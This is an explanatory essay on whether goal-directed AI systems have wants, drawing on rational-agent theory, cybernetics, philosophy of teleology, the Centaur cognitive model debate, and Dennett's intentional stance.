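# Whether a goal-directed AI system must want anything: acting rationally, thinking humanly, and the meaning of machine goals

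## Two aims of AI research: modelling human thought and producing rational action

Artificial intelligence (AI) research builds machines that can reason, learn and act. Since the 1950s it has had two aims, which are easy to confuse. Some researchers want programs that choose effective actions by any means, while others want programs that work through problems the way a person does, so that the programs can serve as theories of human thought. A researcher who only wants effective actions can succeed without settling whether the program has desires, so people disagree about whether such a program has goals in any sense that matters.

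Two people may agree on every fact about how a chess program works and still disagree about whether it wants to win, because they disagree about what the word "want" requires. The program guards its king, sets traps, and finds another line of attack when its opponent blocks the first. One observer says it wants to win because everything it does leads towards checkmate. Another says it doesn't, because it feels nothing about the result and would play just as hard to lose if a programmer reversed one sign in its scoring rule.

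Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers. The computer scientist Audrey Durand noted there that her colleagues have long spoken of "training" a model without supposing that machines learn as people do. She thought words such as "wanting" and "deciding" have become more troublesome as systems have grown more sophisticated, because people are tempted to assume that systems that behave like humans also work like them inside.

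### Four definitions of AI

The usual classification of AI's aims comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure success against human performance or against an ideal standard, rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing given what one knows. Combining these distinctions gives four research programmes, each with its own test of success.

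| | Measured against people | Measured against rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Thinking humanly: the program's steps match the evidence about how people think | Thinking rationally: the program's conclusions follow correctly from its premises |
| **Behaviour** | Acting humanly: an observer cannot tell the program's behaviour from a person's | Acting rationally: the program's actions do as well as one could expect by a stated measure |

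The methods differ as much as the tests. Building a program that thinks humanly requires evidence about people, from introspection, psychological experiments or brain scans, so it is a kind of psychology. The study of rational thought goes back to Aristotle's patterns of valid argument, and in the twentieth century researchers tried to build programs on formal logic. Acting rationally is broader than thinking rationally because some good actions involve no inference. For example, pulling a hand off a hot stove by reflex is better than reasoning about it first.

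Russell and Norvig attach exact meanings to the vocabulary of rational action. An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The word comes from the Latin for "to do" and implies no mind, so that even a thermostat qualifies. A *performance measure* is the standard for scoring an agent's results, and usually a designer sets it. A *rational agent* picks the action with the best expected score, given what it has observed. If $e$ stands for the agent's observations so far, $o$ for a possible outcome and $M(o)$ for the score of that outcome, the rational action is

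$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a, e)\, M(o).$$

For each available action, this rule weights the score of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then selects the action with the highest total.

A route planner can choose between two roads to an airport. The motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 70 minutes on the fifth, when it jams. The back road always takes 40. If the performance measure is average travel time, a rational planner recommends the motorway, which averages 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 minutes. If the designer changes the measure to the chance of arriving within 45 minutes, the motorway scores 0.8 and the back road scores 1, so the same program recommends the back road. Both recommendations are rational, although nothing in either calculation corresponds to caring whether anybody catches a plane. Under the first measure, recommending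 the motorway is rational even on a day when it jams, because the definition of rationality concerns expected results rather than actual ones.

The definition does not even require a system to calculate. An engineer could work out every answer in advance and replace the planner with a long table that lists the road to recommend for each traffic report. The table would contain no probabilities or scores, but by this definition it would be exactly as rational as the planner, because it would make the same recommendations and the definition applies only to choices. Calling a system a rational agent therefore leaves open whether it has desires, and whether anything inside it represents the outcome that its actions promote.

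Russell and Norvig use the word "goal" freely. They expect a computer agent to pursue goals, and they have a separate category for programs that store a description of a desirable situation and search for actions leading to it. A route planner with a destination in memory belongs in that category. An engineer can check this by reading the code, but no one can check a claim about what the planner desires that way.

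### From simulated reasoning to rational agents

The two aims were closely linked at the start. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that tried to solve puzzles and logic exercises by finding a difference between the present situation and the goal, then looking for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation was not yet possible, the program set a smaller goal of making it possible. Newell and Simon also asked people to think aloud while solving the same exercises, and compared the transcripts with the program's record of its steps. They wanted the program to reach correct solutions by the same steps as people, in the same order and with the same detours.

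*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) had already explained how a program can be a theory. The program predicts which problems in a series a person will solve and, up to a constant factor, how long each will take. If these predictions fail, the theory needs revision. For the same reason, Newell and Simon excluded from their simulations any process that people cannot carry out, such as very rapid arithmetic. A cognitive model is a program meant to reproduce the steps and errors of human thought, so a General Problem Solver that finished every exercise instantly would have been a worse cognitive model, even though it would have been better at solving problems.

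The General Problem Solver stored its goals explicitly in memory, and the theory under test included the claim that people do the same. A good match with the transcripts would therefore have been some evidence that the program's goals organise a search as a person's goals do, but not that the program minded failing.

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with the question of whether machines can think. Turing declined to answer it by studying how people use the words, since that would reduce the question to an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator asks written questions and tries to tell a machine's replies from a person's. Any mechanism that produces convincing replies can pass. To do so, a machine would have to talk about its wants as fluently as a person does, but passing would be evidence only about how it talks.

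Few AI researchers worked seriously on passing the Turing test. Russell and Norvig explain why by comparing AI to aeronautics. Engineers achieved flight once they stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics, and their textbooks do not define the goal as building machines that pigeons would mistake for pigeons. The comparison is a good argument about capability, because an onlooker can verify that an aeroplane flies even though it does not flap its wings. It does not settle whether the chess program wants anything, because the two observers disagree about whether wanting is like flying, which many mechanisms can achieve, or more like having feathers, which is specific to how birds are built.

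Rational agents became the dominant framework in AI for technical reasons, unrelated to whether machines want anything. The standard of rationality is mathematically precise, and engineers can often derive a design that provably meets it, whereas human behaviour is suited to one particular environment and has no such compact specification. The framework also covers cases that logic alone cannot handle, because it uses probability to reason with uncertain knowledge and a performance measure to choose actions. Perfect rationality takes more computation than any real machine has, so researchers treat it as a starting point and build systems that approximate it.

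Newell and Simon themselves moved in this direction. In 1976 they measured a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends" in the face of difficulties. Frasca-Spada's *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* quotes this alongside a 1991 definition by James Albus, under which an action is appropriate if it raises the probability of success. She observes that such definitions equate intelligence entirely with intelligent action. She likes their inclusiveness but suspects they omit much of what belongs to the idea of intelligence. Under Newell and Simon's definition, the ends come from whoever states them, so a system can score very highly without having any part in choosing them.

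The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook criticises the approach it teaches. In AI, as in control theory, statistics and economics, people supply an objective and then build something that optimises it, which they call the standard model. This works well for chess, where the rules include the objective, but poorly for driving. A car with strict safety as its only objective would never leave the garage, and nobody can easily specify in advance how much risk, discomfort and annoyance to other drivers a quicker journey is worth. Russell and Norvig conclude that the standard model is probably the wrong one in the long run, and they call the task of making the machine's objective agree with what people really prefer the value alignment problem. Their criticism does not depend on any view about machine desire, since the car fails because staying in the garage scores well by its objective,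 whether or not it wants anything.

### Where language models fit

The AI systems most people now use do not fit neatly into one cell of the table, because their developers train them in stages and apply a different standard at each. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. In the stage called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to give the actual next word a higher probability. *Language models and psychological sciences* (2023) explains this process, which developers repeat over text on the scale of the internet. The standard is what people wrote, so pretraining is closest to acting humanly, although no interrogator takes part.

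Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and makes actions more likely when a numerical reward follows them. For example, a developer gives the model a programming task, lets it produce many attempts, scores each one by running tests on the code, and adjusts the model's parameters in favour of the attempts that passed. The score does not depend on whether a human programmer would have written anything similar. The reward serves as a performance measure, and the aim is acting rationally. The developer can then turn the model into a language-model agent by running it in a loop with tools, so that its text outputs become actions such as running a command or sending a message.

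Neither stage is an attempt at a theory of human thought, although the output can look like one. Many current models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and these passages closely resemble the transcripts that Newell and Simon collected. Newell and Simon compared their program's steps with the steps in those transcripts, whereas a developer who rewards correct answers checks only the answers, so the steps may take whatever form helps to produce them.

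Some psychologists think that language models can explain human cognition. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes them as descendants of older associative networks in psychology and says they could explain an unusually wide range of cognitive processes. This may turn out to be right, but it would be a discovery about systems built for another purpose, and it would need the same kind of evidence as any other cognitive model.

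A model's training history is mainly a reason for caution about easy evidence that it wants something. A model that has learnt to continue human text will write "I want" where people would write it, so the phrase alone is little evidence of wanting. The reward does not settle the question either. It is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the model, and researchers have to examine the finished model to find out whether anything in it represents that number or some other outcome.

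### Centaur and its critics

The language model Centaur belongs on the human side of the table. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by further training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, their collection of 160 psychology experiments transcribed into ordinary language. The collection covers 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of that number. During training they counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so that Centaur would learn to predict people and not the wording of instructions.

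To test Centaur, the team held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability it gave to each of their choices, given their earlier ones. The score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, plain Llama 0.58, and specialised cognitive models from psychology 0.56. These scores correspond to a typical probability for the actual choice of about 64 per cent for Centaur and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared. It also predicted choices well when a familiar task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, when a gambling task had three options instead of two, and in logical reasoning, which the team had kept out of the training data.

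Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition. Many cognitive scientists disagree, and Newell and Simon would have recognised their central complaint. A news story in Science (2025) reports two of the critics' examples: Centaur can recall far more digits than people can, and it can respond with superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, attribute such behaviour to its lack of even the most basic limits on human cognition, and add that predicting behaviour is not enough to explain it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, go furthest, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a real theory of cognition rules things out. No serious theory allows memories of events to become more available as time passes, yet Centaur could probably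 learn to fit data showing that.

Researchers also dispute whether Centaur behaves like a person when it has no human choices to work from. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate the problem with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, until the odds swap after fifty rounds. A trivial model that mostly repeats the previous choice predicts an adaptable player quite well, because the player rarely changes machine. But when the trivial model plays by itself, it stays with the wrong machine after the swap. Centaur showed some of the same weakness. It predicted choices better than plain Llama did, but when given its own previous choices as input, it adapted less, and in some runs it never switched.

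The reference data for that game came from a standard learning model, not human players, so the result is less telling than it first appears. Namazova and colleagues did use human data for another gambling task, the horizon task. People accept a lower immediate return to explore when they have more rounds left, and Centaur did not reproduce this effect. But Binz and colleagues had simulated Centaur on the same task and reported an average reward of 54.12, against 52.78 for people, with a similar amount of exploration aimed at uncertain options. Part of the disagreement therefore depends on which summary of the behaviour is compared. The evidence is clearer on a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur made substantially more errors than people on this test, and a specialised model did better.

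Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. On the four tasks where Centaur had performed best, they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still did better on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial regularities, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate responses. This seems too strong as a complete account, since Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions. The instruction to answer "J" is also an odd test for a system trained to predict what participants did, because if the transcript shows someone pressing other keys, the better prediction is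 that they will keep doing so.

Centaur is still an impressive predictor of human behaviour, but its workings may or may not resemble ours. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) identifies the disputed step as inferring that a model that reproduces human behaviour also shares the mechanisms that produce it. Some later work has returned to models whose mechanisms researchers can read. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a method called GeCCo, in which a language model writes cognitive models as executable code, the form Newell and Simon used. It reports that these models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handcrafted models.

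Centaur's result on the horizon task also shows that a system can behave as if it seeks reward even though its developers never scored it on the reward. The human participants were trying to collect points, and Centaur collected about as many as they did. An onlooker who saw only its choices might say that it was after points too. But its developers scored it on how well it matched people's choices, and the points appeared only as words in a transcript.

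### Four senses of wanting

Well-informed people therefore disagree about whether current AI systems are agents. At the symposium that Facal describes, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that large language models are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they lack beliefs, desires and intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. By Russell and Norvig's definition, a language model that reads messages and runs commands is clearly an agent. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, another philosopher there, traced the difference between the two usages to the origin of an agent's goals, since philosophers expect an agent to pursue its own goals, while computer scientists accept goals assigned by somebody else. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, recommended asking which specific capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

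The same advice applies to "want", which has at least four senses. A system has a *behavioural goal* when its behaviour reliably brings about some outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. It has a *represented goal* when an internal state stands for an outcome and helps select actions that produce it. It has a *purpose of its own* when the purpose arises from the system's own history or needs, rather than being set by a designer or user. It has a *felt desire* when having the desire feels like something to the system.

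## What makes behaviour goal-directed

Behavioural goals are the easiest kind to look for, because an observer can find them without examining the system's insides or asking what it feels, but defining them is harder. Since the 1940s, engineers, biologists and philosophers have tried to explain, without mentioning minds, how a falcon chasing a pigeon differs from a stone rolling down a hill. Most of their definitions either count the stone as goal-directed or exclude the falcon when it fails to catch anything.

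### Purpose as negative feedback

Modern attempts to define goal-directed behaviour began during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the short essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) to this work. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow considered only what goes into an object and what comes out. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.

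"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argues that only some machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving towards a final position. A gun can serve a purpose too, but it works just as well when fired at random. The paper counts a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because reaching a goal is part of how the machine itself works.

The torpedo, unlike the gun, uses negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls its behaviour. Suppose a torpedo has an underwater microphone on each side of its nose, and a ship's engines lie 20 degrees to the left of its course. The left microphone picks up more sound than the right, and a circuit uses the difference between the two signals to turn the rudder to the left. As the nose swings round, the difference shrinks and the rudder straightens. If the ship changes course, the difference reappears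 and the rudder moves again.

The correction has to be the right size. If the torpedo removes a fraction $k$ of its error at each step, the error $e$ changes according to

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t.$$

With $k = 0.5$, an error of 20 degrees falls to 10, then 5, then 2.5. With $k = 2.5$, it goes from 20 degrees on one side to 30 on the other, then 45 on the first side again, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described this kind of overshooting in an imaginary light-seeking machine, and noticed something very similar in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Their definition left out minds, but it led them to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in voluntary movement.

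In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that the definition admitted far too much. He pointed out that the 1943 essay counts any change of an object with respect to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The essay also never defines "correlation", which in ordinary usage can mean any mutual relation, and everything ends up in some relation to something. If a clockwork toy runs down beside a table leg, it has reached a definite position relative to the leg, and on a literal reading that position was its goal. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a machine's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

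The toy poses no serious problem if feedback is required, because no signal from the table leg steers it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. In one example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a driver. They observed that a weapon might be organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. If so, an observer can't always infer a machine's goal from its builders' purposes.

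The car example shows that a man should dodge the car the same way whether a driver or a mechanism is steering it. Taylor could accept this and still maintain that the driver has a purpose and the mechanism does not. In a further rejoinder, he tied purpose to belief and desire, including beliefs that the agent has never consciously considered. By then the two sides were largely using "purpose" to mean different things.

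### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers, among them Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, characterised goal-directed systems by two features of their behaviour, plasticity and persistence. In the simple versions given by Tugby (2024) in *The property of goal-directedness*, a system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for a certain range of disturbances to stay on course. A falcon is plastic because it can close in on its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it adjusts its flight when the prey swerves.

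A marble in a bowl seems to have both persistence and plasticity. It reaches the bottom from any point on the rim, and it comes back if somebody flicks it. Nagel conceded that these two features alone would make "well nigh all processes" goal-directed, which would leave the term useless. He therefore added that the laws of nature alone must not link the disturbance to the correction; only the system's construction may do so. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the flow of steam. Once an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms.

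Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, answers that the marble passes this test too. If someone shatters the bowl, pushing the marble no longer produces a push back, so the link depended on the bowl's construction. Requiring more complexity doesn't help. Bedau imagines a pendulum that is complicated enough to meet that requirement but still has no goal. Its steel bob hangs above an electromagnet from a rubber band whose length varies with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

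Bedau concludes that a system is goal-directed only if its behaviour does some good for something. If a marble in a bowl-shaped organ helped a creature keep its balance, the marble's return to the bottom would contribute to a goal, even though it rolled exactly as it would in an ordinary bowl. This may explain why people hesitate to call the ordinary marble goal-directed, but it fits badly with Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a torpedo that turns back towards the submarine that fired it. The torpedo steers as accurately as ever but benefits nobody. Bedau could reply that homing usually benefits somebody, but then the goal would depend on facts about the torpedo's users that nobody could detect by observing the torpedo's behaviour.

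The 1943 essay excludes the marble by restricting purpose to objects that supply the energy for what they do. But it classes a bird's soaring flight as passive for the same reason, so a vulture gliding on warm air in search of a carcass would have no purpose until it flapped its wings. A better test seems to be whether the object can get past something that blocks its way. A small lump of putty on the side of the bowl can stop the marble for good, because nothing about the marble changes to get it past. By this test the marble has no behavioural goal, or at most a degenerate one, even though it recovers from pushes.

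When someone opens a window, a thermostat keeps the boiler on for longer, and the room stays near the set temperature unless the cold exceeds the boiler's power. Running the boiler is the thermostat's only means of heating the room, but it has a behavioural goal because it does this for as long as the situation requires. The computer scientist John McCarthy maintained that a thermostat also has beliefs about the room, but a behavioural goal doesn't require them.

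The digger wasp *Sphex* looks far more purposeful than a thermostat, but its behaviour can be inflexible. In the usual story, a wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, and goes inside to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. This story slightly simplifies the observations of the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who also saw some wasps stop repeating the inspection after a few rounds. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, cites *Sphex* as the notorious case of missing flexibility, but notes that people sometimes act compulsively and remain agents. She therefore requires agents to be capable of flexible behaviour, but not to show it all the time.

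The definition of persistence refers to disturbances "within a certain range", and the wasp shows why that limit matters. She reliably stocks the burrow across the range that wasps normally meet, with crickets of various sizes at various distances. The experimenter's disturbance falls outside that range. So the wasp has a behavioural goal, but a narrower one than her usual behaviour suggests.

A chess program can adjust to a wide range of disturbances within the game but to almost none outside it. Every reply by its opponent is a disturbance, and the program finds a new route to checkmate from millions of positions it has never encountered. But an ordinary chess program does nothing to stop a spectator from unplugging the computer, even though losing power would prevent checkmate, so its behavioural goal is checkmate within the game.

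### Goals that are missing, unreached or ambiguous

All these verdicts rely on watching systems succeed. In the early 1960s the philosopher Israel Scheffler described what goes wrong when they fail, using the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole. If the hole is empty, there is no mouse for the cat to be related to and no signal from a mouse to guide it. The cat's waiting therefore has no purpose by the 1943 definition, though most people would say that the cat is hunting.

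The mouse may also be there but never come out. On Braithwaite's account, as Tugby reports it, an observer ascribes a goal after seeing similar behaviour succeed, which gives no grounds for ascribing one to a system that always fails. The torpedo with $k = 2.5$ never hits a ship, yet it is surely trying to do something that a torpedo with no microphones is not. Dropping the requirement of success would let too many goals fit, since crouching at a hole is as consistent with hunting birds as with hunting mice.

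One way to identify a system's goal is to ask what it would do in other circumstances. A cat, for example, would pounce if a mouse appeared. This method works well for machines because engineers can arrange the circumstances. Suppose the navy builds a torpedo to hit ships, and on every earlier run "hit the ship" and "hit the loudest thing" predicted the same course. Engineers then test it against a ship towing a noise-maker that is louder than the ship's engines. If the torpedo heads for the noise-maker, its behavioural goal was to hit the loudest thing, even though the navy intended it to hit the ship.

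The remedy has a problem as a definition. The cat can be hunting mice even though it would not pounce if a large dog arrived with the mouse. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the definition circular if interference means anything that keeps the cat from its goal. Tugby shows that philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define properties such as a glass's fragility by what would happen if something struck it. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of some complex systems that no list of "would" statements can replace.

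This failure matters less for the study of machines than it may seem. We can test whether a glass is fragile without a perfect definition of fragility, and a trial with a decoy is informative even though no finite set of trials can rule out every rival goal. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) similarly put empirical testability ahead of philosophical commitments about how to use words when they discuss goals in organisms and machines. Other researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness for the same reason.

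### McShea's fields and the machine that wants nothing

Persistence and plasticity describe what goal-directed systems do without explaining how they do it. Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, argues in *Machine wanting* (2013) that in all such systems a larger field directs a smaller thing moving inside it. For the torpedo, the field is the sound spreading out from the ship. The sound reaches the torpedo wherever it starts, which accounts for plasticity, and still reaches it after it strays, which accounts for persistence. A bacterium swimming up a gradient of food works in the same way. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) gives the example of a dung beetle, which uses the Milky Way as a fixed reference to roll its ball in a straight line away from thieves.

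The small thing must also have some freedom. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, places goal-directedness at intermediate levels of direction and freedom, because something that never strayed could not show that it recovers from straying. The account removes the old puzzle of how a future goal could cause present behaviour, because the field directing the behaviour exists in the present. It does less to exclude the marble, which also strays and returns within a larger field, gravity. McShea and Babcock reject any sharp division between living things that have goals and non-living things that don't, so they may not see this as a problem.

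McShea extends the account to human wants. A person driving to the post office may stop for a newspaper, take a phone call and follow a diversion, yet still arrive. McShea suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the want acts throughout as some kind of field in the brain, enclosing whatever produces thoughts and movements. His claim about machines rests on a separate argument, which goes back to David Hume. Wants are physical things or events, whereas logic leads only from propositions to other propositions, so no chain of logic can end in a want. On Duke University's *Teleology* page, he imagines a purely logical being that meets a charging bear. It correctly concludes that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but it does nothing because it doesn't care. McShea concludes that a pure-logic machine will never want anything, and that nothing will drive its behaviour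 in the way wants drive ours.

Hume's point is sound, but it applies to very few real machines. The rule for rational action combines probabilities with scores for outcomes. Reasoning about the probabilities cannot supply the scores, and a machine that had only the probabilities would indeed stand still in front of a bear. But designers supply the scores separately, and in a running computer they are physical states that affect what the machine does next. McShea allows that the enclosing field could be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate want-driven behaviour, though he suspects that goal direction works better with physical containment and may need new hardware. His conclusion is therefore about machines that only draw inferences. On his account, a homing torpedo, which draws none, is more like a person who wants something than a theorem-proving program is.

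### Degrees of agency

These cases differ so much that a single yes-or-no test is probably a mistake. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung instead uses five dimensions on which a system can score high or low. *Goal-directedness* comes first because without some of it, the system has no goals for the other four to serve. *Autonomy* is the ability to act without a prompt and to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without others' help. *Planning* is the ability to make long sequences of decisions that depend on one another, and *intentionality* is acting for reasons that the system can reflect on.

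One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems can't be ranked. For example, a bacterium moves by itself and changes its surroundings, while the Go program AlphaGo plans far ahead but acts only on a board. Dung rated language models that can only produce text for a person to read as having no efficacy. The language-model agents of 2026 would score higher on efficacy because they run commands and send messages.

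Dung's minimal standard for goal-directedness resembles persistence and plasticity, but adds that ascribing the goal must help someone predict, understand or control the system. Dung argues that all living things and chess engines meet this standard, but a pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't continually seek or maintain any state. The added condition also gives a better reason for excluding the marble. Once an observer knows that it rolls downhill, saying that it aims for the bottom adds nothing. But someone who knows that a thermostat is set to 20 degrees can predict, without having seen the wiring, that opening a window will bring the boiler on. The torpedo, the thermostat, the wasp and the chess program all have behavioural goals, each within its own range.

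At a more demanding level of goal-directedness, which psychologists call goal-directed control, an animal or machine internally represents how valuable an outcome is and, separately, which actions lead to it, and uses both to decide what to do. In habitual control, it has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. The two can look identical until an experimenter changes the value of the outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unpleasant while the rat is away from the lever. A rat that was pressing to get the food now presses less, whereas one that was pressing from habit carries on.

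Before the food changed, both rats had the same behavioural goal, so having a behavioural goal does not establish that a system represents the outcome it brings about. Complexity is also a poor guide to whether a system represents that outcome, since a thermostat's dial arguably stands for a temperature, while nothing in the more complex wasp need stand for a well-fed larva. Whether a system feels anything is a separate question. Dung defines all five dimensions without reference to consciousness, so the definitions allow a being that scores the maximum on every one and feels nothing. Dung considers it an empirical question whether such a being could exist.

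## Goals ascribed from outside: the intentional stance

Dung's condition that ascribing a goal must help someone predict, understand or control a system is close to an older theory by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. An observer who takes this *intentional stance* assumes that the system has certain information and goals, then predicts that it will do what is rational given them. The only test is whether the predictions come true, so the observer doesn't have to look inside the system or ask what it feels.

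### Three ways to predict one chess move

Dennett's main example was a chess computer. Suppose it is playing White and can give checkmate by moving a rook to the far edge of the board, because Black's king is trapped behind its own pawns and no other black piece can help. An observer can predict the computer's next move in three ways.

From the *physical stance*, the observer measures the state of every component and applies the laws of physics. Dennett thought this would work in principle but be "a pointless and herculean labor". From the *design stance*, the observer reads the program and follows its instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. The program might list the legal moves, give a score of 10,000 to any that produces checkmate, and select the move with the highest score. From the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the computer has information about the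 positions of the pieces and aims at checkmate, and can predict the rook move in seconds.

The intentional stance is the quickest way to predict a chess computer's moves, but also the riskiest. If a bug makes the program overlook rook moves of more than five squares, someone reading the code can predict the mistake, but someone assuming rationality will predict the wrong move. If a wire is loose, reading the code won't reveal the error either. Dennett therefore recommended the intentional stance to the computer's opponent, the design stance to its redesigner and the physical stance to its repairman. Even when nothing is broken, the intentional stance often only narrows down the possible moves. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimated that it usually eliminates about 90 per cent of the legal moves in chess, which would leave three candidates out of thirty.

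In 1971 Dennett dismissed doubts about whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires, because his definition did not imply that it does. Anyone who speaks instead of the computer's information store and goal specifications will make the same predictions.

### When an ascription is justified

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) sought rules for deciding which ascriptions of mental qualities to accept. He called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair it. He accepted that a complete listing of a program determines what it will do, with no mention of belief. But the program's present state may be hard to observe, and a simulation could run a billion times too slowly to help.

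McCarthy wrote $B(s,p)$ for the claim that a machine in state $s$ believes the sentence $p$. Anyone can invent such a function, so he gave conditions for a good one:

- The beliefs include some obvious consequences of one another.
- They change for a reason, such as a new observation, and not too fast.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- Some of them express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", and the machine does what it believes will achieve them.
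- The machine believes what it asserts, unless the observer is ascribing a goal that involves lying.
- Where necessary, they include beliefs about the machine's own knowledge.
- They are no more numerous or changeable than the behaviour requires.

The last condition rules out beliefs for stones, since a stone does nothing that a belief would help to account for.

McCarthy described a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribed to it three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs or goals to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was doing so partly "as a provocation".

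A fault in McCarthy's own heating system makes a better case for ascribing beliefs and goals to machines. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck. Asking which part had a false belief, and which had tried and failed, was a quick way to sort through the possible faults.

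Engineers describe a computer at several levels, as voltages in circuits, as bits, and as symbols in a program. Allen Newell, whose General Problem Solver stored its goals explicitly, proposed another level above the program in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), at which goals are ascribed to the machine. A description at this level mentions only what an agent knows, what its goals are and what it can do. A goal is knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent strives to bring about. Behaviour follows one law, the *principle of rationality*: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle.

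The principle leaves many choices open. Newell illustrated this with a short story by Frank Stockton, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival. Her lover must open one, and she signals which. She wants him to live but does not want her rival to have him, so we can't tell which door she chose even from a complete account of her knowledge and goals. Adding preferences and probabilities to the principle settles more cases, but Newell thought no such principle could settle them all, and he called the knowledge level radically incomplete.

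Newell believed that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but he took Dennett's stances to exist only in the observer's interpretation, whereas he considered levels to be real features of machines. For example, an arbitrary electronic circuit has no description in terms of bits, even if an observer wants to give it one. If the knowledge level is also a real feature of machines, the claim that a machine has goals can be false.

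### A goal that no line of code states

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program stated that the queen should come out early. Dennett concluded that the tendency emerged from computations about other things.

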